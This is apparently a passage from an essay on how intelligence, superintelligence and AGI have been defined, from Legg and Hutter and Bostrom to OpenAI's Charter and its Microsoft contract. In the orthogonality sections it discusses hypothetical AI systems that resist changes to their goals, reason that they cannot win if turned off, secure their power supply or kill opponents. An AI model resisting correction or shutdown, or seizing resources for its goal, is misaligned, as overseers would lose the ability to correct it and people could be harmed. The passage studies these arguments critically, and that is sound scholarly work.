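The weights also matter to a mathematical version of the objection that no intelligence is fully general. The "No Free Lunch" theorem of Wolpert and Macready implies, roughly, that if every possible problem counts equally, no method does better on average than any other. Bruce Edmonds argued from this that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that the theorem does not apply because their measure does not weight all environments equally. The reply is correct, but it makes an agent's generality depend on a choice about which environments matter most.

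That decision depends on Occam's razor, and not everyone accepts the justification. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats the measure as a conscientious attempt to define intelligence but rejects its appeal to the principle. Legg and Hutter's evidence is thin. They wrote that people generally consider it rational to prefer simple hypotheses, and that IQ tests reward those who do. Both points concern what people regard as intelligent and don't show that the environments a machine will meet are mostly simple.

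Legg and Hutter acknowledged that nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because no method can compute K in general. To confirm that a program is the shortest one for an environment, one would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and no method can always distinguish them from programs that are merely slow.

Legg and Hutter replied that a definition need not be a test. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a certain list of tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. They argued that it is better to define the ideal and then look for tests that approach it. For intelligence, a tester could run an agent in a large sample of environments and weight each result using a measure of complexity that is computable because it takes running time into account. José Hernández-Orallo had already built something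 similar, a test of letter sequences such as "a, d, g, j" with a calculated complexity for each question. Their main criticism of his test was that it requires the test taker only to predict, not to act.

The choice of reference machine is a more serious difficulty, because it affects the definition itself. A program that is short on one machine may be longer on another. Suppose a second reference machine needs 3 bits instead of 2 to describe the middle environment in the example, and nothing else changes. The weights are now 0.5, 0.125 and 0.125. The specialist still scores 0.5, but the generalist drops to 0.45, so the ranking of the two agents reverses even though neither agent has changed.

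Any reference machine can simulate any other with the help of a translation program, so switching machines adds at most the length of that program to the complexity of an environment. But a translation program of only 10 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple reference machines to make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents, though they admitted that they had no elegant way to choose the right machine.

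### A scale without a human mark

Legg and Hutter deliberately left human performance out of their measure of intelligence. An IQ score compares a person with a population, and they thought this kind of comparison would be useless for machines, because some might be many orders of magnitude better than others and all would keep changing. They wanted an absolute scale, on which a machine's score does not depend on how anyone else performs.

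Anything that receives and sends signals can have a score, including a person pressing buttons on a keyboard. How it works inside doesn't affect the score. Legg and Hutter accepted that a gigantic table of ready-made answers would count as highly intelligent if it performed well enough. They similarly answered Searle that understanding is of no practical concern if it has no measurable effect on what a system does, and that if it does have one, the score already reflects it.

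AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined some years earlier, has the highest possible score on this scale. It considers every computable environment compatible with what it has seen so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward over the whole future. The paper discusses AIXI under the heading of a "super intelligent agent". Nobody can build it, because it would need to know K.

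Legg and Hutter could not say where a person would come on the scale. They expected people to do well in extremely simple environments but were unsure about more complex ones, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, and most environments in the sum are nothing like the world those senses evolved for. They thought a person might not score much higher than some existing learning programs. Even if someone could calculate a machine's score, they could not tell from it whether the machine had reached human level without also finding a way to measure people.

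## Bostrom's 2014 book and its definition of superintelligence

Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence uses people as the point of comparison, unlike Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. He changed which people he meant in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about how machines might come to surpass human thought, why the result would probably be dangerous and how people could prepare for it. The book brought the term to readers well beyond the transhumanists who had used it in the 1990s.

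### From the best brains to "humans"

In his 2014 book, Bostrom tentatively defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". He compared it with humans in general and named no fields, whereas in 1998 he had compared it with "the best human brains" and had included wisdom and social skills among the fields he named. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon quote the 2014 definition from page 22 of the book and build an objection on it.

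The new comparison is less exact, because "humans" could mean typical adults, the best person in each field or everyone working together. Suppose a machine equals the best living specialist in every field but surpasses none of them. If "humans" means typical adults, the machine is a superintelligence, because it greatly exceeds them at almost everything. By the 1998 definition it is not one, because it is no smarter than the best brains.

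Bostrom may have thought the choice hardly mattered. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, Brundage (2015) reports that Bostrom follows Yudkowsky in suggesting that a village idiot is probably closer to Einstein than Einstein is to a superintelligence. If machines go that far, they will pass the typical adult and the genius at nearly the same time. But this is a prediction, and a machine that stopped improving at Einstein's level would still be hard to classify.

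Both changes seem to have come after 2009. In a short essay that year, also called *Superintelligence*, Bostrom still wrote of outperforming "the best human brains". He explained that by "intelligence" he meant a range of cognitive capacities, including creativity, social intuition and wisdom. The 2014 definition still covers social skills, because dealing with people is presumably a "domain of interest". However, Bostrom did not say whose interest counts, and it later became important whether moral reasoning is one of these domains.

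Bostrom again left open how a superintelligence is built and whether it is conscious. In an endnote, he disagreed with Searle and wrote that a machine could have "true intentionality", meaning thoughts that are really about something. He added that the question seemed irrelevant to the book.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. He had called this "weak superintelligence" in his 1998 FAQ. His example is an emulation, which the FAQ called an "upload", running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces a passage in which Bostrom wrote that an emulation 10,000 times faster than a brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. The thesis estimate is reasonable, since four hours at that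 speed amount to about four and a half years of uninterrupted thinking. Bostrom also thought such a mind could watch a falling teacup for several hours. That estimate is less accurate, since a cup dropped from one metre would land after about an hour and a quarter of the emulation's time.

*Quality superintelligence*, an online wiki entry by Pablo and Leo, gives Bostrom's definition of the term as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". In 1998, Bostrom had required a "strong superintelligence" to be both faster and better than a human brain. A mind that worked at human speed but understood proofs no mathematician could ever follow would therefore be a quality superintelligence but not a strong one.

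Bostrom defined the collective form, which was new, as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. An example would be a future scientific community whose members had far better ways of working together and solved problems that are hopeless for science today. In a passage collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s*, he described the internet as a possible backbone of a "loosely integrated collective superintelligence".

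With that phrase, Bostrom reversed his earlier position. In 1998 he had excluded companies and the scientific community, and in 2003 he had explained that such groups are not integrated enough to count as intellects. In 2014 a loosely integrated group could qualify, but only if it vastly outstripped every "current cognitive system". The scientific community of 2014 was one of those systems, so Bostrom avoided the conclusion that superintelligence has existed for centuries.

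This works for 2014, but the meaning of "current" changes with time. A company in 2060 that can do everything all the scientists of 2014 could do, and vastly more, is a collective superintelligence by the standard of 2014 but may be an ordinary company by the standard of 2060. Bostrom's general definition also still requires an "intellect", so he must have been using that word more broadly than he did in 2003.

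How much a group gains from adding members depends on the task. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to this chapter for an online reading group, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. One person thinking ten times faster would find it ten times faster, but ten people searching at once would be only a little faster than one. Large groups can also be slow to respond. If someone steals chewing gum from a shop, working for a huge company doesn't help an employee react faster, although the company may have spent months working out good procedures.

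In the discussion below the guide, one participant argued that science already shows the limits of the collective form. By his count, important advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose by roughly as much. He concluded that adding scientists now achieves almost nothing, and blamed poor organisation. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. His count is weak evidence, because he did not publish the data there and lists of important advances may favour old ones. Still, both explanations are reasons not to assume that a group a thousand times larger would be close to a thousand times more capable.

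Bostrom thought that the three forms would excel at different tasks, but that each could eventually create the others. He called the tasks a system can do by itself its "direct reach", and the tasks it can do by first building something better its "indirect reach". On this view, the forms differ only in direct reach, so which one comes first matters little to his argument about danger.

### Intelligence as skill in reaching goals

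The argument about danger needs a narrower meaning of "intelligence" than the one Bostrom gave in 2009. He provided one in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), a paper whose main ideas he reused in the book. There he used "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Means-ends reasoning is working out which actions will bring about a given result. The definition does not mention wisdom, although prediction would still include good judgement about facts and consequences.

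A planner can use this skill for any purpose. Bostrom therefore proposed the orthogonality thesis, that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where a position on one axis doesn't determine the position on the other. A brilliant machine might have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi forever.

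Bostrom allowed for exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and can alter itself may not stay intelligent for long. He also pointed out that the thesis is about what is logically possible and does not imply that engineers could easily give a machine whatever goal they liked.

*Bostrom on superintelligence 1* (2014), a blogger's reading of the book, points out that much depends on what "intelligence" means. People like to think that wisdom and benevolence come with intelligence, because that is how they picture intelligent humans. But if intelligence is only skill at means-ends reasoning, it guarantees neither. Part of the thesis therefore follows from Bostrom's definition. Someone who insists that a mind devoted to counting sand is not intelligent may agree about what such a mind could do and simply be using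 the word differently.

Bostrom combined this thesis with another to show that a danger exists. The second thesis is that, whatever an agent's final goal is, the agent will usually be more likely to achieve it if it survives, acquires resources and keeps that goal, so a wide range of agents would probably pursue these things. The paperclip maker in his 2003 paper is one example, because it would resist any change to its goal.

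The orthogonality thesis alone does not show that dangerous machines are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people defend the modest claim that an intelligent machine with bad goals is possible, then argue as if they had shown that one is probable. This is a fair warning to readers, since something can be possible but too unlikely to plan for, such as a coin landing heads a thousand times in a row. Whether machines would have harmful goals depends on how engineers build them, which no definition of intelligence can settle.

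### Müller and Cannon's two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon reduce the case for danger to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. Together, these are supposed to imply that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

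In the first premise, "intelligence" means general intelligence, the kind people have, but more of it. Bostrom's 2014 definition uses this sense, since it covers virtually all domains. In the second premise, "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to goals that someone has already set. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion does not follow from them.

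Müller and Cannon then consider what follows if "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout. People can ask whether their goals are good, change them after reflection, and act on the change, so an intellect far better than people at nearly everything should be able to do so too. Someone who had grown up wanting only to make paperclips could come to see that this was a poor aim. They think the orthogonality thesis would need "very substantial new arguments" on this reading.

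Suppose instead that superintelligence means instrumental intelligence. Programs already play chess and Go far better than any person, yet they are not dangerous, because they have no model of the world outside the board. A chess program becomes dangerous in Bostrom's sense only if it works out that it could win more often by securing its electricity supply or killing its opponents. To do that, it has to consider a situation wider than the game. Müller and Cannon regard this ability as a mark of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

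Defenders of the argument expect an advanced Go program to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary and ask why a machine capable of the first thought should not also be capable of the second.

Their own example of an adult playing chess with a child suggests that stepping back lets an agent see more of its situation, but what the agent does next depends on what it wants. The adult may see that the point of the game is for both to enjoy it, and let the child win, but the adult already cares whether the child is happy. A machine that cared only about winning could notice just as quickly that the child was upset and still have no reason to lose.

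### The replies, and what each side needs moral facts to do

The mathematician Olle Häggström gave a fuller answer in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He says he would find it hard to name any aspect of intelligence that could not serve some goal. A Go program that reasons about its power supply is still reasoning about how to win, so the line is not arbitrary.

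Häggström accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal. But to decide whether another goal would be better, it needs a standard, and that standard is its current goal. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips will evaluate a switch to protecting ecosystems by whether it would produce more paperclips, which it usually won't.

A machine might change its own goal in unusual cases. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI captures a machine whose goal is to make paperclips and threatens to destroy every paperclip it comes across unless the machine adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal instead. If the machine agrees, the captor will create and maintain a heap of a hundred quadrillion paperclips. The machine rewrites its goal because doing so will lead to more paperclips.

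Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from coming to believe it. A superintelligence can consider the thought that the moon is made of green cheese, but it is intelligent enough to see that this is false, so it won't believe it. It may likewise consider but not believe that "killing all humans has negative utility". For a machine that values only victories at Go, utility means victories, so the sentence is false if killing all humans leaves the number of victories unchanged.

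This reply assumes that "better" and "negative utility" have no meaning apart from an agent's own goals. If there are moral facts, a machine might discover that killing everyone is wrong, whatever its goals are. Häggström concedes that his reasoning here is partly circular, because he assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of any kind.

He says the more hopeful view requires that objective moral truths exist (moral realism), that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them (which he calls moral cognitivism), and that knowing them compels the agent to act on them (moral internalism). He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute all three parts. Müller and Cannon argue only that defenders of the case for danger have not shown why a general intellect would fail to reach moral insight, or would ignore it. They do not claim to have established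 the three parts themselves.

Defenders need only one of the parts to fail. A con artist can know what other people consider wrong, use that knowledge to deceive them, and feel no urge to stop. If a superintelligence could be like that, even an excellent understanding of ethics would not make it safe. Müller and Cannon mention this possibility, but reply that anyone who relies on it must explain how an agent can have moral insight without being motivated by it.

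In 2012 Bostrom also suggested that, even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, an agent could be excellent at means-ends reasoning but lack some faculty needed to understand those facts. This is consistent with his narrow sense of "intelligence", but it fits less easily with the 2014 definition, which Häggström takes to include ethical reasoning. Bostrom could answer that "virtually all domains" allows an exception, but the exception would then be the ability that might have made the machine safe.

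A machine that obeyed moral facts might not be safe for people either. In the 2014 book, Bostrom considered the possibility that morality requires maximising pleasure. A superintelligence that followed this morality would have strong reason to convert all the matter it could reach, including human bodies, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure. He suggested a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way and the machine would use the rest of the accessible universe to maximise pleasure. Müller and Cannon admit that human extinction might be ethically best, but say that it would then be odd to call it a risk.

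Häggström has the stronger argument on whether the case for danger collapses. That case concludes only that there is a risk, so it needs a fair chance that some superintelligence would keep a harmful goal. The fact that people sometimes revise their goals does not show that every general intellect would. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis that would be enough here, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible. But Müller and Cannon are right that the definition of superintelligence does not imply that a machine's goals are fixed, and anyone who relies on fixed goals has to argue for them separately.

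### Whether intelligence can be "super" at all

Other critics doubted that intelligence is something a machine could have far more of than humans do. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, argued in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that intelligence has many dimensions, so the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it hid thousands of nuts, which few people could do. Later that year François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* that intelligence is always specialised for a particular body and environment, so a human brain placed in an octopus might not keep the animal alive for long.

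The economist Robin Hanson had said something similar when the book appeared. In a passage that Brundage quotes, he called intelligence "just the name we give to being better at many mental tasks". He thought that people achieve this with many good mental modules, and that there is therefore no single place to improve it.

Bostrom's definition can withstand the first part of this objection, because it refers to domains in the plural and does not combine them into one score. If a person scores 6 for mathematics, 8 for conversation and 3 for memory, a machine that scores 20 for each is superior. In *Superintelligent*, a wiki entry from the year before Kelly's essay, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) also grade a machine separately in each domain. Their grades run from "subhuman" to "optimal", which means that nothing could do better. They count a machine as a superintelligence if, in every cognitive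 domain, it is either optimal or better than all humans by a significant margin. They include "optimal" because in games like noughts and crosses, a careful human can always draw, even against a superintelligence.

Häggström gives a similar answer. He calls intelligence "a multidimensional phenomenon" and defines an increase in it as a gain in at least one dimension without a loss in any other. Some pairs, such as the squirrel and the forgetful mathematician, cannot be ranked this way, but "smarter than humans" still has a meaning.

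Kelly also argued that every design involves trade-offs, so no single machine can excel at everything. If so, a superintelligence could be well defined and still impossible to build. Yudkowsky replied to Chollet that generality comes in degrees, and that people, however specialised, can do many more kinds of things than chimpanzees can. Goertzel had defended the word "general" in much the same way.

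The objection weakens Bostrom's account of the intelligence explosion more than it weakens his definition. As Brundage explains it, Bostrom treated the growth of intelligence as the effort put into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. In this formula, intelligence is a single quantity that can go up or down. If intelligence is instead a collection of separate skills, a machine might improve at programming while its other abilities hardly changed.

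The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Brundage also quotes, raised the possibility of a "wall" at which problems become too complex for any mind. Such a wall might explain why whales and elephants, which have bigger brains than people, are not superintelligent. Good had thought that some whales might be ultraintelligent. If there is a wall, Bengio said, computers might become as smart as people and have much quicker access to knowledge, which he considered very different from superintelligence. The difference is less clear under Bostrom's 2014 wording, because a machine that reasoned like an ordinary person but could instantly draw on everything ever written about law, medicine and history would greatly exceed a typical adult in all of these fields.

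### How the book spread the word

The New York Times ranked *Superintelligence* 17th on its list of best-selling science books for August 2014, which was high for a work of academic philosophy. Brundage reports that Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended it enthusiastically. Musk also gave $10 million for research on keeping advanced AI safe, including $1.5 million intended for a centre led by Bostrom. An online reading group worked through the book week by week.

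Brundage, reviewing the book in the journal *Futures*, called it "by far the best work on these issues to date" and thought it had demolished the view that people could go on ignoring the risks of superintelligence. He was less impressed by the last chapters, where Bostrom recommended, for example, that society speed up beneficial technologies and slow down dangerous ones, but gave little idea of which ones or how. Brundage also thought that Bostrom had not settled whether a single project could rapidly outstrip the rest of the world.

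An interviewer in *Letter from Utopia* pointed to a different tension, between the book's great urgency and its advice to deliberate slowly and carefully. Bostrom wrote in the book that people facing an intelligence explosion are "like small children playing with a bomb".

Newspapers and websites mostly covered the subject by writing about its famous supporters. Business Insider gave seven reasons why Musk was wrong to believe that robots would kill everyone, and Popular Science published "Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better". Brundage complained that such articles often pointed to the limits of existing AI. Those limits do not refute Bostrom, who had written about machines that might be decades away and argued that making them safe could take as long. Many readers thus came to think of "superintelligence" as a dangerous machine, although the definition does not require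 it to be dangerous.

In April 2015 Bostrom told MIT Technology Review that his ideas were catching on at major technology companies. He was not a neutral judge of this, but Musk's donation gives the claim some support.

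## AGI in company missions and contracts: DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft

Two years after Shane Legg called machine superintelligence an "almost taboo" subject, he co-founded DeepMind to build general intelligence. By 2019, OpenAI had made AGI its official purpose and written the term into a contract with Microsoft.

### DeepMind's mission

Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis, a neuroscientist, had met Legg at University College London. In August 2010 both men spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, the annual conference of the institute that Yudkowsky had co-founded. The investor Peter Thiel helped fund the institute, and his venture-capital firm became one of DeepMind's first backers. Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funded research on the dangers of AI, invested later. Some of DeepMind's early investors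 therefore already took Good's and Vinge's ideas seriously. Google bought the company in 2014.

DeepMind's founders talked about AGI, but they left the term out of the company's motto, "solve intelligence". Hassabis often added a second step, using intelligence to solve everything else. The motto sets no human standard and no point at which intelligence would count as solved. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence also sets neither. It rewards doing well across many different environments. One of DeepMind's first successes, a program that learned to play dozens of Atari games from the screen image and the score, did this on a small scale.

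DeepMind later described its purpose as solving intelligence "to advance science and benefit humanity". After Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023, the mission became to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Almost any AI company could adopt that mission, including one that built only expert systems.

### OpenAI before it adopted the term

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In their announcement, they wrote that they wanted to "advance digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity, and that AI might in the extreme case match human performance on "virtually every intellectual task". They did not use the term "AGI". According to a Verge report reposted by techyes, exhibits from a 2026 trial suggest that Musk largely drafted the original mission.

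OpenAI has since described its beginnings differently. In a court filing against Musk, OpenAI (2025) claimed to have had "one mission" since December 2015, to ensure that AGI benefits all humanity. It had reason to stress continuity, because Musk was accusing it of abandoning its original purpose. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* goes further and credits the 2015 founders with a definition of AGI that OpenAI published only in 2018. OpenAI's claim of a single mission is fair if it means that the company always hoped to make very capable AI benefit everyone, but wrong if it means that the wording never changed.

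The term was already in use around the company before 2018. AFP's *Microsoft boss to testify on his role in OpenAI's founding* (2026) quotes a January 2018 email in which Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, discussed a discount on computing power for OpenAI. He could not tell what research OpenAI was doing, but he had gathered from Musk that it felt it was close to "some big AGI" breakthroughs. Most of his colleagues were sceptical.

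OpenAI formally adopted the term in its April 2018 Charter, which gave the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". About a week later, however, Jack Clark (2018), OpenAI's strategy and communications director, used different wording in written testimony to the US House of Representatives, saying that the company's goal was to ensure that "powerful artificial intelligence" benefits all of humanity.

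The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported that OpenAI's mission would now be to develop AGI. The Charter is less definite. It says that OpenAI would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. OpenAI also promised to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shared its values, took care over safety and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The definition of AGI therefore had a practical use from the start, because OpenAI needed some idea of what AGI was to judge whether another project was close to building it.

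### From intellect to paid work

Good's definition required a machine to surpass people in every intellectual activity, and Bostrom's required it to do so in practically every field. OpenAI's definition compares machines with people at jobs, which makes it easier to apply in one respect, because employers already compare workers and pay for the results. It also avoids Searle's question about understanding, since a machine can do a job well whether or not it has a mind.

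Gubrud's 1997 definition is the closest earlier one to OpenAI's, because it was also based on whether machines could replace people at work. But Gubrud required machines to be usable in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations, while OpenAI required only "most" work. If "most" means more than half, AGI could arrive while people were still better at 49 per cent of the work in the economy. Neither definition counts anything outside the economy.

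Every other part of the definition also needs interpretation:

- "Humans" could mean typical workers, the best worker in each occupation, or people with no training in the job.
- "Economically valuable" could cover only paid work, or also unpaid work that people would otherwise have to buy, such as looking after one's own children.
- "Work" could include physical labour, which would require a robot, or only what people do at a desk.
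- "Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost. A machine whose translations are slightly worse than a translator's but cost a thousandth as much may win the customer anyway.
- "Highly autonomous" excludes a tool that needs constant direction, but does not tell anyone how much supervision is too much.

The Charter refers to "systems" in the plural and, unlike Gubrud's definition, has no condition about general knowledge. A collection of specialised programs could therefore satisfy the Charter's definition even if none of them is general.

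In the OpenAI Charter's definition of AGI, "most" applies to the work, not to the people. Reuters misreads the definition when it asks what "most people" means. A chess program that beats nearly everyone is therefore no closer to meeting the definition.

### One system, several verdicts

Suppose a company builds a system that can do any desk job, from bookkeeping to legal research, and works unsupervised for weeks. In each job, it is better than the typical worker but worse than the top tenth. It has no body and cannot do physical work.

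Suppose an economy has 100 workers. Forty-five work at desks and earn an average of $100,000 a year. The other 55 lay bricks, nurse patients, cook and drive, and earn an average of $50,000. The desk workers receive $4.5 million of the $7.25 million total pay.

| Reading of "humans at most economically valuable work" | Share of work at which the system wins | AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Typical workers, counting jobs | 45% | No |
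| Typical workers, counting pay | 62% | Yes |
| Typical workers, leaving out physical jobs | 100% | Yes |
| The best workers, on any count | 0% | No |

Counting tasks instead of whole jobs changes the first verdict again. If a fifth of each physical job is paperwork, the system outperforms people at 45 per cent of the work plus a fifth of the other 55 per cent, or 56 per cent in total.

If work is measured by pay, a system can stop being AGI without getting any worse. If the company sells the system cheaply, the price of desk work will fall too. Suppose the going rate for a desk job falls to $20,000 while physical jobs pay what they did before. Desk work is then worth $900,000 out of $3.65 million, or about 25 per cent, so a system that was AGI when it went on sale is not AGI a few years later. OpenAI could avoid this by using prices from a fixed year, but the definition does not name one.

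This looseness may not matter much in a statement of purpose. A charity can work to end poverty without settling whether the poverty line is $2 or $3 a day, and OpenAI could likewise work towards AGI while disagreeing about borderline cases. But it matters a great deal when a payment or a property right depends on whether a system counts as AGI.

### OpenAI's later wordings

In February 2023 OpenAI went back to defining AGI by intelligence. In the essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman described AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", and the company's web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the same description. By this wording, the office system above might be AGI whatever happened to wages, and its lack of a body would hardly matter. But "generally smarter" is no easier to measure than "economically valuable", and the new wording does not specify which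 humans either.

Altman also treated the first AGI as one point on a continuum of intelligence, with progress continuing beyond it. He wanted society to adjust gradually, and expected OpenAI to need to develop new safety techniques as its models became more powerful. On that view AGI may not arrive on a particular day, although OpenAI's contract with Microsoft was based on the assumption that it would.

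In July 2024 OpenAI gave its employees a scale of progress with five levels. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, described them as follows:

1. Chatbots that hold a conversation.
2. "Reasoners" that solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools to hand.
3. Agents that can take actions.
4. AI that can help with invention.
5. AI that can do the work of an entire organisation.

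Executives reportedly told staff that OpenAI was at the first level and close to the second. Goldman noticed that AGI was not on the list and asked whether it was meant to be the fifth level, the fourth or an unannounced sixth.

The Charter's definition does not settle which level counts as AGI. If agents at the third level could replace most individual workers but could not coordinate a company, they would meet the definition two levels below the top. At the fifth level, an AI that did the work of a university would exceed the definition, but one that did the work of a small bookkeeping firm might fall short of it. The levels also don't form a single scale, because the second concerns the difficulty of problems, the third acting in the world and the fifth scale. A system could therefore help with inventions, a fourth-level ability, before it could reliably book a flight, a third-level one.

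In its 2025 court filing against Musk, OpenAI used the shortest version yet, describing AGI as "artificial intelligence with the ability to outperform humans". This leaves out the range of tasks, so read literally it covers even the chess computer Deep Blue. OpenAI was presumably summarising for a judge and meant AI that outperforms humans across a broader range of tasks.

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company that can make profits for investors while pursuing a stated public purpose. Its mission still referred to AGI afterwards. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) gave it as "to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity". He did not define the term, and used it only once more, for other companies' "AGI efforts". Elsewhere he wrote of "truly general AI" that OpenAI wanted as many people as possible to have, and of "superintelligence" that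 a handful of companies might control. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found that the principles put less emphasis on AGI than the Charter did, and more on who holds power.

Between 2015 and 2026, OpenAI's aim stayed roughly the same, but its description of the AI it was aiming for changed. It first described AI that matches humans on nearly every intellectual task, then AI that outperforms them at most paid work, then AI that is generally smarter than them, and then AI that outperforms them, without specifying at what. The Charter's definition had by far the largest practical effect because it went into the contract.

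### The 2019 contract

OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money for computing power, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. AFP puts Microsoft's eventual total at $13 billion. In its report on the partnership, Fortune (2019) explained AGI as an attempt to get computers to learn new skills and complete varied tasks as humans can. Altman said publicly that AGI would be the most important technological development in human history.

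The contract was more specific than Fortune's explanation. Its text became public in 2026, when Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins went to trial. Musk lost, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. A note from The Verge, also available as techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, shows that the 36-page agreement used the Charter's definition but in the singular, "a highly autonomous system". A thousand specialised programs might together pass the Charter's test, but Microsoft could have argued that no single one of them was AGI under the contract.

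OpenAI announced in 2019 that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. It later wrote on its website, in a passage Goldman quotes, that "the board determines when we've attained AGI" and that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms do not cover such a system. The board belonged to the nonprofit, which was supposed to put the mission before investors. Heise online's *General artificial intelligence* cites a New York Times report that the clause was meant to prevent Microsoft from misusing AGI.

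According to heise, Microsoft would have lost access to all of OpenAI's technologies, but OpenAI's own wording excludes only the AGI system. Under that wording, Microsoft could have kept using earlier models, although their value would presumably have fallen quickly once OpenAI was selling something that could do most people's jobs.

Microsoft accepted these terms because it did not expect them to apply. Its executives had few reservations about them in 2019, according to The Information, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. The terms became a problem for Microsoft once it had built products such as its Copilot assistants on OpenAI's models and AGI no longer seemed impossible.

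The columnist Matt Levine made fun of the arrangement in 2023, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reprints in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). Levine imagined OpenAI building a benign superintelligence, sending its investors a cheque for the limited return they had agreed to, and saying "bye", leaving them to wail without legal recourse. The joke is close to the founders' design, because OpenAI capped investors' returns so that the rest of the wealth from AGI could go to humanity.

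A board that alone decides whether AGI has arrived has an obvious conflict of interest if the company gains from its decision. When Goldman wrote in July 2024, Altman was both chief executive and a board member. She also pointed out that most of the board had changed after it dismissed him in November 2023 and he returned.

### The $100 billion condition

In December 2024 The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had added a financial test for AGI the year before. According to the report, which Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. Those profits were about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI gave investors.

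Willison asked whether AGI now simply meant $100 billion in profit. The words "only when" make profit a necessary condition but leave room for others, so they do not equate the two. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit test as an addition to the Charter's definition, which fits those words better. heise reports that a model would count as AGI as soon as it "generates" $100 billion, which makes profit sufficient and requires the model to have actually made the money. In the wording that Willison quotes, the systems need only be able to generate it.

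The report gives no time limit for the required profit, so it is unclear what counts as the "ability" to generate it. A product that earns $5 billion a year would reach $100 billion after 20 years, if no competitor overtook it. Someone could claim on the day it went on sale that it had this ability, and nobody could prove otherwise for two decades. OpenAI was losing money at the time and, according to The Decoder, did not expect an annual profit before 2029.

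The condition makes sense as a way to protect investors, because OpenAI could not withhold AGI from Microsoft until it had systems capable of earning enough to pay its early investors all they were due. But it is an unreliable test of intelligence. A company with a monopoly on one narrow but very popular program could earn $100 billion, and the program would count as AGI. If two companies built machines that could do every human job and competed until the price barely covered their costs, neither would make much profit, so neither machine would count as AGI.

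Reuters compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, which pay out to insurers after a disaster. Some early bonds had vague triggers, and a dispute over a 2008 hurricane led to a five-year legal fight. Issuers then moved to triggers that anyone can observe, such as wind speed at a particular place. The profit test was a step in this direction, but it can miss the event it is meant to detect, just as a slow storm can flood a city without reaching the wind speed in the contract.

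### Nadella's objection and the expert panel

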